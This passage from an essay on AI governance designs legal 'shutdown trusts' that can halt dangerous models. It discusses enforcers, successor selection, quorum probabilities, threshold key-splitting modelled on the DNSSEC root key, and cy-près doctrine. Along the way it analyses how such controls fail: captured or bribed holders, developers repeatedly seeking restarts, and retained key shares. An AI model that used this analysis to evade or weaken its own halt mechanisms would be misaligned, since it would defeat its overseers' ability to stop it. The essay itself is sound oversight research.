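Some courts let outsiders sue if they have a special interest in a charity, a stake that sets them apart from the general public. In one case that Ellerin discusses, New York's highest court allowed a suit by a small, clearly defined group who had first claim on a foundation's money and would have lost that position entirely. Courts keep the category narrow to protect charities from vexatious lawsuits by people who have nothing at stake and have not looked into the facts. In 2006, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the Hershey school's alumni association could not sue, and the Friends of the Barnes also failed to win the right to sue.

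Shutdown authority fits this category badly. If Heron broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could point to an injury of its own, but only after the harm had happened. Before a release, everyone runs much the same risk, so no one has a special interest in preventing it.

Gillen proposes a more generous rule that would let the founder of any kind of trust name enforcers. Judges could also hear anyone with a sufficient interest in the matter, unless the founder had ruled this out. To discourage abuse, he borrows from the rules for shareholders who sue on a company's behalf. Applicants would have to warn the trustees first, act in good faith, and show that the case appeared to be in the trust's interests. A judge would have to approve any settlement.

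That last condition would help with a problem in the Robertson case, where the family accepted a settlement that ended its own oversight of Princeton. Gillen's rule is a proposal for Canadian law, but founders elsewhere could write something similar into a trust document, for example by naming a university department and a consumer group as reserve enforcers.

### Who supervises the enforcer

An enforcer can be lazy or captured too. Gillen asks who monitors the enforcer, and concedes that a named enforcer may have no more incentive to act than the trustee has to obey. He says a founder may still name one, rather than just look for a better trustee, in order to choose a trustee for particular skills and feel safer because somebody else is watching. This applies well to AI, because the people best able to judge a model will often have worked for AI companies. The enforcer can be a retired judge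 or an auditor who has never worked in the industry and can hire technical advisers.

Cayman law lets a trustee, another enforcer or anyone the trust document authorises sue an enforcer who neglects a duty. If there is only one enforcer and the document authorises nobody else, only the trustees can do so, and they are unlikely to sue an enforcer for supervising them too loosely.

Appointing two or three enforcers, each able to sue alone, would make capture harder and let each of them take a negligent colleague to court. It would also make harassment easier, since a developer would need only one friendly enforcer to tie up the trustees in court whenever they considered a halt. The founder could reduce this risk by making an enforcer who sues in bad faith pay the legal costs personally.

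Fixed terms would limit the time a developer has to befriend an enforcer, and a ban on reappointment would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on renewals. But shutdown trustees may go years without using their power, and an enforcer who leaves after three years may never have seen a difficult case. Longer, staggered terms would keep some experience in the office.

Enforcers could also be required to publish an annual report. It might cover which releases they had reviewed, whether the trustees had recorded reasons for allowing each one, and what complaints had arrived. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell whether the enforcers had found no problems or had failed to look. In the Smithers case, the attorney general apparently had no procedure to check whether the hospital was keeping its promises.

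Finally, the founder could require a court's approval before an enforcer settles a case or drops a serious complaint. This works only if somebody argues against the request. Otherwise the judge will probably approve whatever the enforcer and trustee agree on, as judges tend to do when trustees ask for changes that nobody opposes. A second enforcer would be the obvious person to object.

### Suing over a halt, or the lack of one

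An enforcer should be able to challenge trustees who wrongly halt a system or wrongly let it run. The enforcer is needed more when they let it run, because the people a halt would have protected may not know they were in danger, whereas a developer whose model is halted will go to court itself, with good lawyers. An enforcer is still useful when a halt is wrongful, because the developer will defend its own interests, not the trust's purpose. If a trustee halted Finch to please a competitor, for example, Finch's developer might be content to get its model back, but the enforcer could ask the court to remove the trustee.

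Failures to halt are also harder to prove. By analogy with *AA v JTC*, a judge would probably ask whether reasonable trustees could have let Heron run, and if the technical evidence were disputed, the answer would often be yes. It is easier to prove that trustees skipped a required step. If the founding document obliges them to consider a halt before every major release, the enforcer can take them to court for failing to do so.

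Litigation may be too slow to help. The court in *AA v JTC* took less than four months to decide a request that it readily approved, and Adele Smithers's dispute lasted eight years. Hershey is more hopeful, because the judge there froze the sale within two weeks of the request. But temporary orders usually keep things as they are until the court can decide, which favours caution if the model is still unreleased but lets it keep running if millions of people are already using it.

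The founders could therefore write a short automatic delay into the special share or contract that binds the developer. If an enforcer filed a challenge before a release, the developer would have to wait perhaps 14 days while a judge considered a longer freeze. Each enforcer might get only one such delay per model, so that nobody could block a release indefinitely with repeated challenges. To halt a system already in use, the enforcer would still have to persuade a judge first, which seems right if hospitals depend on it. A halt that the trustees had already ordered would stay in force during a challenge unless the court lifted it.

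Much of the evidence would be secret. A report on how Heron could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous to publish, and the developer will regard its test results as trade secrets. Courts can sit in private and restrict who sees documents, but the widow's side in the G Trust litigation broke such orders in pursuit of family shares, and a leaked recipe for a pathogen would do far more damage. If the evidence is classified, the enforcer will need a security clearance, so a government that can refuse clearance can influence who the enforcer is.

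The enforcer must also find out about problems. In the Vitae case, the donors found out because the charity's former project director contacted their lawyer, and in the Smithers case, the widow's accountants examined the hospital's books. The equivalent for a shutdown trust would be a right for the developers' staff to speak to the enforcer in confidence, and a right for the enforcer to send in independent testers. The developers would have to agree to both in their contracts with the trust, because an enforcer's ordinary rights cover only the trust's documents.

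## Choosing successors and dividing the power among them

An enforcer can take the holders of a shutdown power to court only after they have departed from its original purpose. The founder can make such a departure less likely by deciding in advance who fills each vacant seat, and can limit the damage from a bad choice by requiring several holders to agree before they use the power.

### How small losses add up

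Suppose one person holds the power at a time, each holder chooses the next, and each handover preserves 90% of what remains of the founder's priorities. After two handovers 81% remains, after seven less than half, and after ten about 35%. Even honest holders would cause this decline if each chose a successor who agreed with them about nine things in ten. Ten handovers take 50 years if each holder serves for five, but handovers can come sooner than founders expect, as they have among the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

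The 90% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If each handover preserved 98%, about 82% would remain after ten, but if each preserved 80%, only about 11% would remain.

The example also assumes that lost priorities never return. Sah and Stiglitz (1991) allow for recovery in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, which models organisations whose leaders choose their own successors. A good leader picks a good successor with probability *q*₁, and a bad leader does so with a lower probability, *q*₂. The long-run probability that the current leader is good is *q*₂ / (1 − *q*₁ + *q*₂).

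Their "good" leaders are good at choosing people, but the same formula can describe loyalty to a purpose. If a loyal holder picks a loyal successor 90% of the time and a disloyal holder does so 10% of the time, the chance of having a loyal holder falls to 55% after ten handovers and levels off at 50%. If the founder restricts whom holders may choose, so that a disloyal holder picks a loyal successor 30% of the time, the long-run figure rises to 75%. Limiting the worst choosers can therefore help a lot, even if the best ones choose no better than before.

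A written purpose also slows the decline, because successors can read the founder's own words instead of relying on what their predecessors told them.

### Four ways to fill a seat

The simplest method is to let the existing holders choose. They know the work, and no outsider can install a friend without first winning them over. But people tend to choose others like themselves, which lets drift from the original purpose continue from one generation to the next. Capture is also hard to reverse, because a captured majority will pick its own replacements. Sah and Stiglitz found that when one leader chooses a whole group, the group's quality is no worse on average than if several leaders had chosen, but varies more. A founder who lets the chair fill every seat is therefore more likely to get either a very good committee or a very bad one.

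An outside body, such as a university or a court, can interrupt this drift because it does not share the committee's habits. However, anyone who gains control of that body also gains control of the committee. The body may also choose carelessly if it does so only once every five years, and it may have little say over its nominees afterwards, as Lincoln University found with the Barnes board. Dividing the seats among several unrelated bodies would force a developer to win over more than one of them.

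Holders could also be elected, but the founder would have to decide who votes. If the four developers in the earlier example voted, they would probably prefer holders who seldom halted anything, and three of them could elect people hostile to the fourth. A public vote would make it harder for a developer to dismiss the holders as a private club, but it would also reward candidates who promised to keep popular models running, and developers could pay for their campaigns. Elections suit bodies that should follow changing opinion, so they are poorly suited to keeping holders to the founder's original purpose.

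The last method is a lottery among people who meet published qualifications. A developer cannot befriend the next holder in advance because nobody knows who it will be, and current holders cannot pick people who think as they do. But whoever decides who is qualified can still fill the pool of candidates with friends. If 30% of a large pool secretly favoured one developer, a random draw of five people would give that developer a majority about 16% of the time. If 10% did, the chance would be under 1%. A lottery therefore works well against a small infiltration but rather poorly against a large one. It may also select somebody who meets every formal requirement but has poor judgement.

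Since these methods fail for different reasons, a founder could combine them. For example, two outside bodies might fill one seat each, a lottery might fill two more, and the existing holders might choose the fifth member for experience. No developer could then win a majority by influencing only one of the methods. This argument is based on how the methods work, since hardly any shutdown committees exist to compare.

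### Terms, removal and conflicts of interest

Staggered terms slow down a hostile appointer. If five holders serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, an appointer needs three years to replace a majority. If all five terms end together, the appointer can replace everyone that year. Staggering also keeps experienced members on the committee, though it can preserve their bad habits. The founding document should fix the number of seats, because otherwise someone could dilute the existing members' votes by adding new members, as the Barnes trustees did when their board grew from five to fifteen.

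An appointer who can dismiss holders can replace them without waiting for a vacancy. Since 1914, Congress has allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition and consumer agency, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these grounds. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissal as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

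The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. It found the commissioners' protection from removal unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. On the same day, the court voted five to four to preserve similar protection for Federal Reserve governors, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026).

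The president could therefore probably remove members of a federal AI shutdown commission at will, unless the court treated them like central bankers. The ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it should not stop a private trust from protecting its own holders from removal. The trust's founding document could allow removal only for stated causes, such as missing meetings, hiding a financial interest or refusing to consider a halt when the document requires it. A court should decide whether a cause exists. If the other holders decided, three of them could remove the two who wanted to stop Heron.

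Protection from removal also protects holders who are lazy or have drifted from the original purpose. Fixed terms limit how long they can stay, and some can be removed sooner if neglect is defined by something a judge can check, such as attendance.

Conflict-of-interest rules prevent capture through money. The trustee who took a job with Heron's developer and then tried to halt Finch would have lost the seat on accepting the job. The rules should also cover the first years after a holder leaves, because someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has reason to please that developer now. But strict rules exclude many of the people who understand AI models best, and they do little to prevent drift, since holders with no financial interest may still come to think like the engineers they talk to every week.

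### How many holders must agree

Now suppose that five holders vote independently. If a halt is unwarranted, each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting for it. If a halt is warranted, each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing. The quorum determines how often these individual mistakes become mistakes by the whole committee:

| Votes needed to halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of a missed halt |
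|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

When one vote is enough for a halt, the committee avoids a wrongful halt only if all five holders judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance of a wrongful halt is 41%. When all five must agree, a single timid holder can prevent a warranted halt. The chance that none of them is timid is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, so the committee misses 67% of warranted halts. For the rows in between, the calculation adds up the chances of every combination of votes that produces the mistake.

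*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) contains the formula, applied to committees that approve or reject business projects. If a halt is treated as the project, the paper's results show that a higher quorum always reduces wrongful halts and increases missed halts. The best quorum depends on how often a halt is warranted and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the committee grows, its best quorum grows too, but by less than the number of new members.

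For example, suppose one in twenty of the models that come before the five holders needs halting. Lowering the quorum from three to two is worthwhile if a missed halt does more than about 27 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Lowering it again, from two to one, requires a ratio of about 970. The ratio could easily exceed 27, and perhaps 970, for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it would be below 27 for one that might merely embarrass its developer.

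### When holders make the same mistakes

The table assumes that one holder's mistake makes another's no more likely. This assumption fails when holders choose one another, because they tend to pick people who share their views and therefore their blind spots. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1991 model, the quality of two managers is correlated if the same leader chose both, but not if different leaders did.

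If all five holders always reached the same judgment, the committee would be no more reliable than a single holder. Whatever the quorum, the chance of a wrongful halt would be 10% and the chance of a missed one 20%. If they all followed the chair half the time and judged independently the rest, a quorum of three would produce wrongful halts 5.4% of the time and missed halts 12.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% and 5.8% if they always judged independently.

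Choosing holders separately solves only part of the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems* that mathematical results called jury theorems suggest groups can judge better than individuals, but only in suitable circumstances. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the classic theorem's assumption of independence often fails because jurors, like the members of many expert panels, all rely on the same evidence. If Heron's developer leaves a failed test out of its safety report, the omission can mislead every careful reader, whether there are five or fifty.

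The founder could therefore give some holders money to hire their own testers, and require everyone to record a provisional view before the committee meets. Holders should still discuss the decision afterwards, because discussion can improve their votes even though it makes them less independent. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members share only a yes or a no, but members of a real committee can change their minds when one of them points out a missing test.

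### Halting and resuming

There is a good case for requiring a smaller quorum to halt a system than to restart it, because wrongly halting a system is usually easier to undo than failing to halt one that should have been stopped.

If two of the five holders can halt Heron but three can restart it, the other three can reverse the halt the same afternoon, which makes the smaller quorum almost useless. Restarting should take four votes, so that the two who ordered the halt can maintain it. In general, the quorums for halting and restarting should add up to more than the number of holders.

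The developer can also keep applying to restart Heron. Suppose Heron is still dangerous, each holder has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing to restart it, and the developer applies every month for a year. If three votes are enough and each month's votes are independent, the chance that at least one application succeeds is 51%. If four votes are needed, the chance is 8%. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the same people looking at the same evidence will often vote as they did the month before. But the developer can use each refusal to learn which holder to try to win over.

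If two holders were enough to order a halt, they would wrongly stop about one harmless model in twelve, and a competitor that gained control of two holders could keep Finch off the market indefinitely. The founders could let two holders order a short halt and require a third holder's agreement to extend it, which would give the others time to examine the evidence.

If terms are staggered so that one seat opens each year, a hostile appointer would need four years to make halts impossible under the two-vote rule, because until then two of the original holders could still order one. The hostile appointees could order wrongful halts after two years.

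### Dividing a cryptographic key

A cryptographic key can build the quorum into the system. If Heron's weekly approval needs four of the five holders, any two can stop Heron by withholding approval, and four must agree to restart it. This single threshold produces both of the quorums suggested above. But Heron would also stop if two holders died or went missing, even if nothing was wrong with it.

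In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a key in this way. The paper starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks, and each person's share need be no longer than the secret.

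The simplest useful version divides a secret among three people so that any two can recover it. It works because two points determine a straight line but one does not. The arithmetic here is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder, so 21 becomes 4.

1. The secret is 11. The person dividing it picks a random number, say 5, and forms the line 11 + 5*x*. At *x* = 0, the line's value is the secret.
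2. The three holders receive the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. These are 16, 21 and 26, which become 16, 4 and 9 modulo 17.
3. The first two holders can recover the secret by comparing shares. From 16 to 4 is a change of −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from 16 gives 16 − 5 = 11.

One share reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret remains equally likely. The first holder's 16 would fit a secret of 0 if the random number had been 16, a secret of 1 if it had been 15, and so on through all seventeen possibilities. Real systems replace 17 with an enormous prime number so that nobody can feasibly guess the secret. For a quorum of three or more, they replace the line with a curve that takes that many points to determine.

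A thief might still steal one share this year and another in five years. To counter this, *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, has the holders refresh their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. They add a random line whose value at *x* = 0 is zero. If that line is 3*x*, the first holder adds 3, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, and their new shares are 2, 10 and 1.

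The new shares, 2 and 10, still give the same secret. The change from 2 to 10 is 8, and subtracting 8 from 2 gives −6, which is 11 modulo 17. A thief who has the first holder's old share, 16, and the second holder's new one, 10, calculates a change of −6, or 11, and gets 16 − 11 = 5, which is wrong. Without knowing which line the holders added, the thief cannot rule out any of the seventeen possible secrets.

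No single holder should choose that line, because anyone who knew it could convert old shares into new ones. In the method of Herzberg and colleagues, each holder picks a line and sends the others the amounts to add. Here they might pick 4*x*, 9*x* and 7*x*, which add up to 20*x*, or 3*x* modulo 17. A thief must then steal a full quorum of shares between one refresh and the next. If a secret must last five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, the thief has one week instead of five years. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the same technique to a recent American standard for digital signatures.

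Refreshing protects a fixed group, so replacing a holder takes another step. *Pivot* (2026) describes how a quorum of the old group can transfer a secret to a new group, which may have a different size and quorum, without reassembling the secret. Under a four-of-five rule, two old holders who disliked their successors could block the transfer. The founding document should therefore oblige departing holders to take part and let a court order them to do so.

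Neither step cancels the old shares. The first two holders' shares, 16 and 4, will still produce 11 after any number of refreshes, because the secret has not changed. Shamir pointed out that a departing holder's share is gone only when even that holder cannot access it, and nobody can prove that they have kept no copy. Four former holders with copies from the same period could keep approving Heron after leaving office. Only a new key would stop them, and the developer would have to program Heron to reject the old one.

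The mathematics also works the same way whatever the holders' motives. Four bribed holders produce as valid a signature as four honest ones, and at the next refresh they all receive new shares. Dividing a key determines how many people a developer must corrupt, so the founder still has to choose people who are hard to corrupt.

### The holders of the internet's root key

The internet has had a working system of this kind since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. PTI operates this key and performs the other technical functions known as IANA. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers.

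ICANN relies on 21 outside volunteers to help control the root key. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites in the United States. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the key there. The other seven volunteers hold shares of a secret that unlocks the key's backups, and five of them must combine their shares to recover the secret.

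Each officer carries the key to a safe deposit box rather than part of the root key. The box contains a smart card, which the officer uses at a ceremony on site. The policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so the security evidently comes from the boxes, the building and the witnesses. The policy also requires emergency procedures in case too few volunteers can attend, so they may not have an absolute veto.

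ICANN chose the first holders, effective 16 June 2010, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010). Anyone may now apply by submitting a statement of interest, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. When a vacancy arises, staff assess the applicants on file for integrity and technical understanding, and consider the diversity of the whole group. Successful candidates must pass a background check and usually wait in a pool of backups. The role is closed to anyone from an organisation affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that helps maintain the root.

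Officers have no fixed term, but IANA can retire them after five years. It retires at most one at each regular ceremony, starting with the longest-serving, so that the others can pass on their knowledge. It can also dismiss officers who attend no ceremonies in a year. Departing officers hand over their credentials at a final ceremony, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Holders of backup shares have no term limit, but must prove every year that they still have their shares.

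The list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that turnover was slow at first. Ten of the 14 original officers served for at least twelve years, well after IANA could have retired them. Turnover then sped up, and 14 of the 21 current holders took their positions in 2022 or later. Four of the founding holders remain, and three of them are among the seven with backup shares.

The system has performed well by its own standards, and IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. But its operator chooses the people who are supposed to watch it, and the ban on affiliates only partly fixes this weakness. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an alternative in US Commerce Department material from 2008, would have divided the key itself among several organisations. For AI, that would be the safer model if one developer might otherwise control both the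 equipment and the choice of holders.

The root key's volunteers also have an easier job than shutdown trustees would. They check that staff follow a published procedure, and officers practise this once or twice a year. Their record is good evidence that a divided key can survive changes of personnel, but weak evidence that its holders would resist pressure, because the volunteers do not have to decide whether a profitable product is too dangerous to run.

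Replacing the root key has been much slower than replacing its holders. ICANN first published the latest key in the root on 11 January 2025, after delays caused by the pandemic and an equipment upgrade. Computers around the world then had to add it to the keys they trusted. The switch took place on 11 October 2026, the first since 2018. ICANN said it had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN will not revoke the old key until January 2027. A shutdown trust would have far fewer systems to update, but it would depend on the developers to update them. Their contracts should therefore set a deadline for accepting a new key and let the trustees' own engineers check that the old one no longer works.

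## Cy-près and deviation: how courts adapt an old purpose

Replacing the holders and keys keeps a shutdown power working, but it does not help if the purpose is out of date. The founder may have named a model that no longer exists, or described dangerous models by a feature they no longer share. Charities often face this problem because they can last for centuries. Courts deal with it mainly through cy-près, a doctrine that lets them replace a failed charitable purpose with one close to it. The name comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

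### The test

Under the traditional American test, a judge asks four questions in order:

1. Is the purpose charitable? If not, the doctrine does not apply.
2. Has the purpose become impossible, impracticable or unlawful to carry out?
3. Did the founder have a general charitable intent? A person who leaves money to a village school may care about educating children anywhere, or only about that school. If only the school mattered, the property usually goes back to the founder or the founder's heirs.
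4. Which substitute is close enough?

Lopez (2009) explains in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* that section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code loosens the last three parts of this test. It lets a court act when a purpose has become "wasteful", a ground probably meant for funds that have outgrown their purpose. It presumes a general intent, so opponents of a change must prove that the founder cared only about the original purpose. The substitute need only be "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". Founders can avoid most of these rules by naming their own substitute, though Lopez found that some courts had ignored such instructions.

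England's *Charities Act 2011* requires trustees to seek a new purpose when the old one needs replacing, and lets either a court or the Charity Commission approve it.

| | Traditional American test | Uniform Trust Code, section 413 | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the purpose change? | When it is impossible, impracticable or unlawful | Also when it is wasteful | Also when it is fulfilled, when others already provide for it, or when it is no longer a "suitable and effective" use of the property |
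| Must the founder have had a general intent? | Yes, and whoever wants the change must prove it | The law presumes it | Usually not, once the gift has taken effect |
| How close must the substitute be? | As near as possible | Consistent with the founder's charitable purposes | The court weighs the spirit of the gift, closeness to the old purpose and present usefulness |

A recent English case depended on the last row. In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired banker, anonymously put £500,000 into a trust that was to grow until it could pay off the whole national debt. The fund reached about £600 million, but by then the debt was about £2.3 trillion, and a judge found the chance of ever paying it off "vanishingly small". The trustee proposed spending the money on charitable causes across the country. The attorney general wanted to use it to reduce the debt immediately, which would have saved £5.6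 million a year in interest, enough to raise primary school spending by £1.19 per pupil.

The judge chose the attorney general's plan, and Lord Justice Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, upheld the decision. The court's task, he wrote, was to find an appropriate purpose for this particular gift, not the best use of £600 million, and the trustee's plan put nothing toward the debt. The court preferred a close substitute with almost no effect to a distant one that could have done a lot of good. This should reassure a founder who fears drift but worry one who fears a dangerous model, because people could die if a shutdown power had almost no effect.

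### Deviation

Deviation, the doctrine that allowed the larger Barnes board, changes only how a trust is run. Unlike cy-près, it does not require a general charitable intent. Under section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, as published by the Maine Legislature, a court can change a trust's terms if, because of circumstances the founder did not anticipate, the change would further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the founder's probable intention as far as it can.

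The two doctrines can be hard to tell apart. JD Supra gives the example of a charitable trust whose trustee may invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities. If this rule defeats the trust's purposes, a court could relax it under either doctrine, and the practical difference is hard to find. For a shutdown trust, a rule that the trustees must meet in person is plainly administrative, and the aim of preventing mass deaths is plainly the purpose. A list of the models they may halt could be either. Trustees who want to change the list would probably call it administrative to avoid an argument about whether the purpose has failed.

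### A fund to end slavery

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to a board of trustees for books, newspapers and speeches that would "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left another $2,000 to help people who had escaped slavery. Some of his heirs challenged the gifts, and the judges were still considering the case when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

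The heirs could now argue that Jackson's purpose was complete and the money should go to the family. His object, they said, was "not to educate, feed, clothe or transport slaves; but to free them", and the nation had now freed them.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed in January 1867. Its opinion, *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, describes Francis Jackson's immediate purpose as the moral education of the public and his ultimate object as a better life for Black Americans. Abolition had not fully achieved either. Jackson had also set no end date for the fund and hoped that the board would become permanent. The judges relied on similar English cases, including one about Lady Mico, who in 1670 had left £1,000 to buy the freedom of slaves. After Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, a court let her fund, which had grown a hundredfold, pay for schools for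 the freed people.

Four of Jackson's seven active trustees wanted to give part of the larger fund to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper with a circulation of no more than 3,000, and the rest to a commission that ran schools for freed people in the South. A court official recommended giving the schools all the money left in that fund, and the court agreed. It directed the last $1,049.90 of the smaller fund to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

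The dispute continued for two more years. Chief Justice Chapman recounts in *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869) that four trustees refused to give the schools more than $5,000. They wanted to spend the rest on winning Black Americans the vote, which they believed Jackson would have preferred. Chapman replied that the court could not reopen its decision and that a political campaign was not a charitable purpose anyway. The four said they would rather be removed than carry out the order, and the court removed them.

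One of the four was the founder's brother, Edmund Jackson, who wrote in a letter that the court had no right to decide what happened to the legacy. But William Lloyd Garrison, another trustee and a famous abolitionist, had recommended the schools in 1867, noting that Congress had recently guaranteed the vote to freedmen in the South. Six years after the founder's death, his allies disagreed about what he would have wanted.

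The case gives trustees a good answer to anyone who says their purpose is fulfilled, because they can point to a wider aim behind it. But the court also changed the character of the gift by applying money Jackson had given for agitation to schools, partly because the law does not regard political campaigning as charity. By analogy, a court might redirect a fund for halting dangerous AI systems to courses on AI safety, which are easier to defend as charitable but would not halt any system.

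### A fund too large for its county

Beryl Buck lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, and died in May 1975. She left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable purposes "in that county". Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998), in *The San Francisco Foundation*, put the gift at $7.6 million, mostly in Belridge Oil shares. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, gives a higher figure of about $11.7 million for the estate's tax deduction for the shares. Shell bought the shares for about $253 million in 1979, and by early 1987 the trust was worth around $450 million.

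Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the trust's income, recalls in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that it served five counties but gave far more to Marin than to the other four combined. Its rules allowed it to change a donor's purpose without going to court only if its distribution committee was unanimous. In January 1984 four members voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained. The majority then asked a court to change the purpose, which the unanimity rule did not prevent them from doing.

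Buck's general charitable intent was clear from the will, so the case depended on whether the restriction had become impracticable. The foundation argued that it had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", because the same money could do more good in poorer counties nearby. It did not claim that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, or that it had met all of the county's needs. John Simon, a Yale professor, added that Buck had thought she was making a much smaller gift. He argued that a court should ask whether she would have wanted to share such unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours.

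Marin County, the attorney general and Buck's lawyer, John Cook, opposed the change. Cook said Buck would have wanted the restriction whatever the size of the gift. He also recalled that she and her husband had thought the shares were worth much more than their market price, which makes the surprise less complete than Simon suggested.

The judge, Homer Thompson, refused to hear evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so its staff testified against grants that it had praised for years. This enraged the charities that had received the grants. The foundation's argument was also awkward because its director had reported in 1983 that Marin had more worthwhile requests than the trust's income could cover.

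After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned. Other objectors kept the case going, and on 15 August 1986 Thompson ruled that cy-près did not apply. He found that Buck had meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid the lawyers more than $12 million, including about $3.9 million to those who had tried to change its purpose. Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered whether inefficiency could be enough to justify cy-près.

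Section 413 might not have changed the result. "Wasteful" suits a fund with more money than it can usefully spend, and the foundation's own director had said that Marin could use the money. The English statute is more promising for such a request, because it covers areas that have ceased to be "suitable". But English courts have also been careful about changing the place a gift serves. Lewison discusses a 1643 gift for the poor and apprentices of Kensington, which was then a village. The gift's income grew from £10 a year to more than £2,000. In 1881 the court allowed spending on hospitals, schools and evening classes, but the scheme remained centred on Kensington.

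The Buck ruling suggests that trustees who may halt AI models that help people make biological weapons cannot expect a court to redirect them to models that help with cyberattacks merely because they could prevent more harm there. The original power has not failed as long as it still prevents some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Purposes that are not charitable

Cy-près does not automatically apply to a non-charitable purpose trust, because the doctrine first requires the trust to be charitable. In Jackson's case, the Massachusetts court reasoned that judges need more freedom to adapt a charity than "a mere private trust", because the whole public has an interest in a charity and the law lets it last for ever. If the purpose of the four developers' trust failed, each company would ordinarily recover its veto.

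Deviation may help where cy-près cannot. The Uniform Trust Code applies to trusts "charitable or noncharitable", in the words of the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111*, and the wording of section 412 does not limit it to charities. Judging from this wording, a court could probably update the terms of a non-charitable shutdown trust if the change served the existing purpose.

Places that permit purpose trusts differ on how far a court can change a trust's purpose or terms. The Cayman statute extends cy-près to STAR trusts. If the terms become impossible, impracticable, unlawful or so obsolete that they no longer achieve the trust's general intent, the trustee must ask the court to reform them, unless the trust document provides its own method. If the court cannot reform them consistently with that intent, the trust fails. Jersey's court can also substitute a purpose consistent with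 the founder's original intention, whether or not the purpose is charitable. Delaware courts can hardly ever change a declared purpose, so a founder who wants a shutdown power to adapt must write the method for changing it into the trust.

### A named model and a computing threshold

Suppose a trust lets its trustees halt Heron 3 and any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The number of operations is a rough measure of the computing power used. The founders wrote that they feared AI would help amateurs make biological weapons.

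Fifteen years later, Heron 3 is gone. Engineers have found ways to train models with much less computation, and nobody needs 10²⁶ operations any more. A new model, Kestrel, took a tenth of that to train and gives better advice on making pathogens than Heron 3 did. The trustees cannot halt Kestrel or any other model now running.

If a court accepts the purpose as charitable, it must decide whether that purpose has failed. Halting Heron 3 is impossible, but it is harder to decide whether the threshold has failed, because somebody might train a model that large again. In a case cited in *Jackson v. Phillips*, an English judge upheld a gift of land for plague victims although there had been no plague for more than 180 years. Kestrel's developer could say that the shutdown power may likewise still be needed. The trustees could reply that a plague hospital will still be useful if the plague returns,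 whereas the threshold was only a means of identifying dangerous models and no longer identifies them.

The founders' stated fear of biological weapons would help the trustees show general intent. Another English case discussed in *Jackson v. Phillips* would help too. It concerned a legacy to continue a periodical called *The Voice of Humanity*, which had stopped appearing before the will was made. The judge held that the gift was for the publication, not its principles, so it lapsed. But he added that if the periodical had still existed at the date of the will and closed later, the court would have carried out the general intention. The trustees' position is closer to that second situation, because Heron 3 was running when the founders signed.

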